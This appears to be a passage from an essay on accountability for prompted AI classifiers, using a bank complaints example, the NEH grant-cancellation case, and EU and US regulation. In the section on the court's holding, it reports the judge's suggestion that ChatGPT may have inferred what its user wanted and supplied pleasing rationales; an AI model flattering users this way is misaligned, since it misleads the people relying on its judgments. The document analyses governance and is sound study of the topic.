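A person with both sets of skills would probably write better prompts. The bank should still divide the decisions among several people, because the person who writes a rule has trouble noticing what it leaves out.

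| Role | Who it could be at the bank | What this person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rule owner | The head of complaints | What counts as a complaint, including exceptions |
| Independent tester | An analyst who did not write the prompt | How to test the prompt, and whether the results are reliable |
| Approver | A manager who answers for any harm to customers | Whether the error rates are acceptable, and what the classifier may do without review |
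| Appeals handler | An experienced complaints officer outside the team that runs the classifier | Whether the decision about a particular customer was right |

The approver must be able to refuse a release, and the appeals handler must be able to reverse a decision. A small firm could manage with two people, as long as whoever wrote the prompt neither approves it nor hears the appeals.

Palla and colleagues ask which prompt edits need formal documentation. Documenting every changed comma would waste time, but small edits can change decisions. The bank can easily store every version, so it mainly has to decide which edits need a new signature. It could base this on how many labels an edit changes. About 39 of a day's 5,000 labels change when the bank reruns the messages through Jev with the prompt unchanged, so an edit that changes 45 may need only a note from the tester, whereas one that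 changes 300 should go to the approver. Any edit that alters the meaning of the rule should also go to the approver, even if it changes few labels, because the customers it affects may not have written that day.

When the classifier gets something wrong, the bank also has to work out who should fix it. Palla and colleagues point out that the cause may be the wording of the policy, the model's interpretation of it, or both. The bank can often narrow this down by giving the prompt and the message to two people who haven't seen the model's label.

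- If they make the same mistake as the model, the rule owner has to change the rule.
- If they both get it right, the rule is clear enough for people, and the tester has to look for wording or a model that works better.
- If they can't decide from the text, the engineers have to find out what information is missing.

### The humanities grants

In spring 2025, US officials used a prompted classifier to help cancel grants, with almost none of these safeguards. McMahon (2026) gives a detailed account in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a case she decided as a federal judge in New York.

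The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds research, museums and archives. Experts review each application, a council makes a recommendation, and the agency's chair decides. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable.

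On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, the cost-cutting body also behind the Veterans Affairs tool. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh had worked in government or managed grants before. To find more grants to cancel, Fox turned to the ones that staff had rated "not applicable".

Fox gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to start with yes or no and add an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and later testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

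Many things relate "at all" to an idea as broad as inclusion. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, the digitisation of old Boston Pops concert tapes, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read war literature.

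The staff ratings could have served as a rough test set. People who knew the agency's work had already judged that these grants had no connection to DEI, so each yes from ChatGPT was a disagreement that someone should have looked into. Fox treated these grants as additional ones to cancel. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had seriously reviewed the answers, and neither Fox nor the government could name a grant Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

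Fox copied the explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the list to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, who did not know that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald still noticed that some made no sense. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any grant whose rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then sent the termination letters from outside the agency's email system, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

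In the first days of April, DOGE terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. The version of the termination letter that McMahon reproduces refers to the agency's priorities and the President's agenda, but mentions neither DEI nor ChatGPT. A museum of ornamental metalwork therefore could not have known that its grant was on the list because ChatGPT had connected its work with "inclusivity".

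### How many grants the process flagged

Some accounts exaggerate ChatGPT's part in this. For example, devtake's *A judge killed DOGE's grant purge* reports that the two men used ChatGPT to flag 97% of grants as DEI. In McMahon's figures, 97% is roughly the share of grants that DOGE cancelled. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared about 40.

McMahon counts 1,057 grants, about 70% of the total, that DOGE cancelled because the process had marked them as related to DEI. She doesn't separate ChatGPT's answers from the staff's ratings, so ChatGPT's share is unclear. DOGE cancelled roughly 400 others without marking them as DEI, because the Biden administration had awarded them, so even a perfect classifier would not have prevented those cancellations.

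### What the court held

McMahon ruled for the grant recipients on 7 May 2026. Most of her ruling concerns the government's powers and would still apply if people had labelled every grant by hand.

| Subject | What McMahon held | Would a more accurate classifier have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Congress gave DOGE no power to choose or end NEH grants | No |
| Free speech | The government may not end grants for private work because of the viewpoint it sees in them, or because of their association with the previous administration | No, since it didn't matter whether the DEI labels were correct |
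| Equal protection | The government used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants | Probably not, since Fox also searched for words such as "tribal" and "gay", and defended labels based on race |

McMahon's holding about AI is narrower. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. She rejected this and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. In the part on equal protection, she said more generally that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they count as its own under the Constitution.

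McMahon did not forbid agencies to use AI, nor did she set a standard for prompts or testing. The recipients had also claimed that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts often use to review poorly reasoned agency decisions. She left that claim undecided, partly because it was unclear whether her court could hear it. So the case hasn't settled whether a one-line prompt with an undefined term is too careless a way to make such decisions.

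McMahon also suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons that would please him. Models sometimes behave like this, but the opinion cites no test of whether ChatGPT did so here. The words "relate at all" could by themselves explain many of the strange answers.

The court ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and barred it from ending the same grants again on similar grounds, but did not order immediate payment. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, but must comply with the ruling in the meantime. The plaintiffs have their own appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) lists it for argument on 29 May.

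In *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), the law firm Feldesman expects the ruling to help people challenge similar uses of AI by other agencies. It may well, but a district court's opinion doesn't bind other judges, and an appeals court could reverse it. The constitutional limits also apply only to the government, not to a private bank. Still, a court would probably be no more sympathetic to a bank that blamed its model for rejecting a customer than this one was to DOGE.

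### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the provider of an AI system and its deployer. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The maker of a general-purpose model has separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. Article 53, for example, requires the maker to provide documentation of the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it.

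A bank that buys a finished classifier is a deployer, but one that writes its own prompt may also be a provider. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the purpose of an existing system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk. The high-risk purposes listed in Annex III include assessing people's creditworthiness and filtering job applications, but not sorting complaints.

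If the bank replaced its complaints prompt with one that scored loan applicants, it would probably take on a provider's duties even though it had not trained a model. Those duties include risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules on Annex III uses were to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A bank should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

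The Act doesn't specify whether a prompt edit counts as a change to the system. It requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A prompt that gave the system a new purpose would qualify. A clearer definition of one term probably would not, if the bank had described in advance what kinds of edit it would make and how it would test them.

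### US guidance for banks

US banking supervisors use the term model risk for the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a wrong or misused model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out how banks should control this risk in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They wanted each model validated by people who had neither developed nor used it, much like the independent tester above.

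The 2011 guidance also covers models from vendors. A bank should ask the vendor for test results, check that the model works for the bank's own purpose, and document and justify any customisation. It should also plan for the vendor withdrawing the product. A policy prompt looks much like customisation of a vendor's model. The guidance calls for new validation after material changes, but it predates prompts and doesn't define when a prompt edit is material.

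Revised guidance from April 2026 appears to exclude generative AI. If so, it doesn't settle the question of prompt edits either. It is also unclear how supervisors would treat a decision model, which writes no text but may be built on a model that does. The bank is still responsible for work it hands to a vendor, under separate 2023 guidance on outside suppliers.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a more specific duty on online platforms. Under Article 15, they must report at least once a year on how they use automated moderation, regardless of who made the model. The report must cover the purposes of the automation, indicators of its accuracy, its possible error rate and any safeguards. Very large platforms report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by language.

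The Act doesn't mention prompt edits, so a platform could change its prompt many times and report one error rate for the whole year. Suppose a platform's error rate is 2% for eleven months and 14% in the month after a bad edit. With the same amount of content each month, the annual rate would be 3%, and readers of the report wouldn't learn about the bad month. A platform could avoid this by reporting an error rate for each major version of its prompt.

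The Act gives users some protection in individual cases. A platform that removes a post must tell the user why and whether it used automated means. Most platforms must also accept complaints about these decisions for at least six months, and they can't decide them by automated means alone.

### Records and appeals

An appeals handler can't review a decision without a record of how the organisation made it. In the humanities case, the government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. After the court ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more, which showed how DOGE had used ChatGPT. The recipients might never have learned this without the lawsuit.

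The change log records the prompt and the model version. For each decision, the bank should also keep the exact text the model received, after any shortening, and the name of anyone who reviewed the result. It can't count on rerunning the message later, because the vendor may have retired the model. The bank should keep these records for at least as long as customers can complain. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Since the records contain customers' messages, the bank also has to limit who can read them and delete them when the retention period ends.

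Customers can appeal a decision only if they know about it. Someone whose complaint went to the ordinary queue will usually notice only a slow reply. The bank could add a sentence to its automatic acknowledgement, such as "We have treated your message as a question. If you meant to complain, reply COMPLAINT." This would cost almost nothing and would catch some complaints that the classifier gave a very low probability.

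Like other reviewers, the appeals handler should decide the case before looking at the model's label, but may use information the model never had, such as the customer's earlier letters. If the classifier applied the rule correctly but the result still seems unfair, the case should go to the rule owner.

A successful appeal can also help customers who did not appeal. Once the bank has corrected its prompt, it can run the last month's mail through it again and look for other messages whose label changes. Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a library of difficult cases for testing, and decided appeals would be a good source of them.

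### Whether a prompt makes accountability weaker

Palla and colleagues give the main reason to think that prompted general models make it harder to assign responsibility for decisions. The policy writer, the prompt engineer and the model's maker all influence a decision, and each can plausibly blame another. A bank that trains its own classifier at least controls the labels and can keep the weights. Its annotators may also object to a vague rule, as people probably would have if asked to label a thousand grant descriptions for DEI without a definition of it.

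However, a prompt leaves a readable record of the rule, which helped McMahon as it had helped the reporters in the Veterans Affairs case. She could see from a single line that Fox had asked an extremely broad question without defining its main term. The prompt also made it harder to present the terminations as the result of a careful review.

The humanities case supports both views, because the prompt made the process easier to judge afterwards but did little to stop it at the time. The bank benefits from having a readable rule if it keeps every version and gives the tester and the appeals handler access. Access alone would not be enough. McDonald read some of the rationales before most of the letters went out and objected to them, but he had no practical power to stop the terminations.
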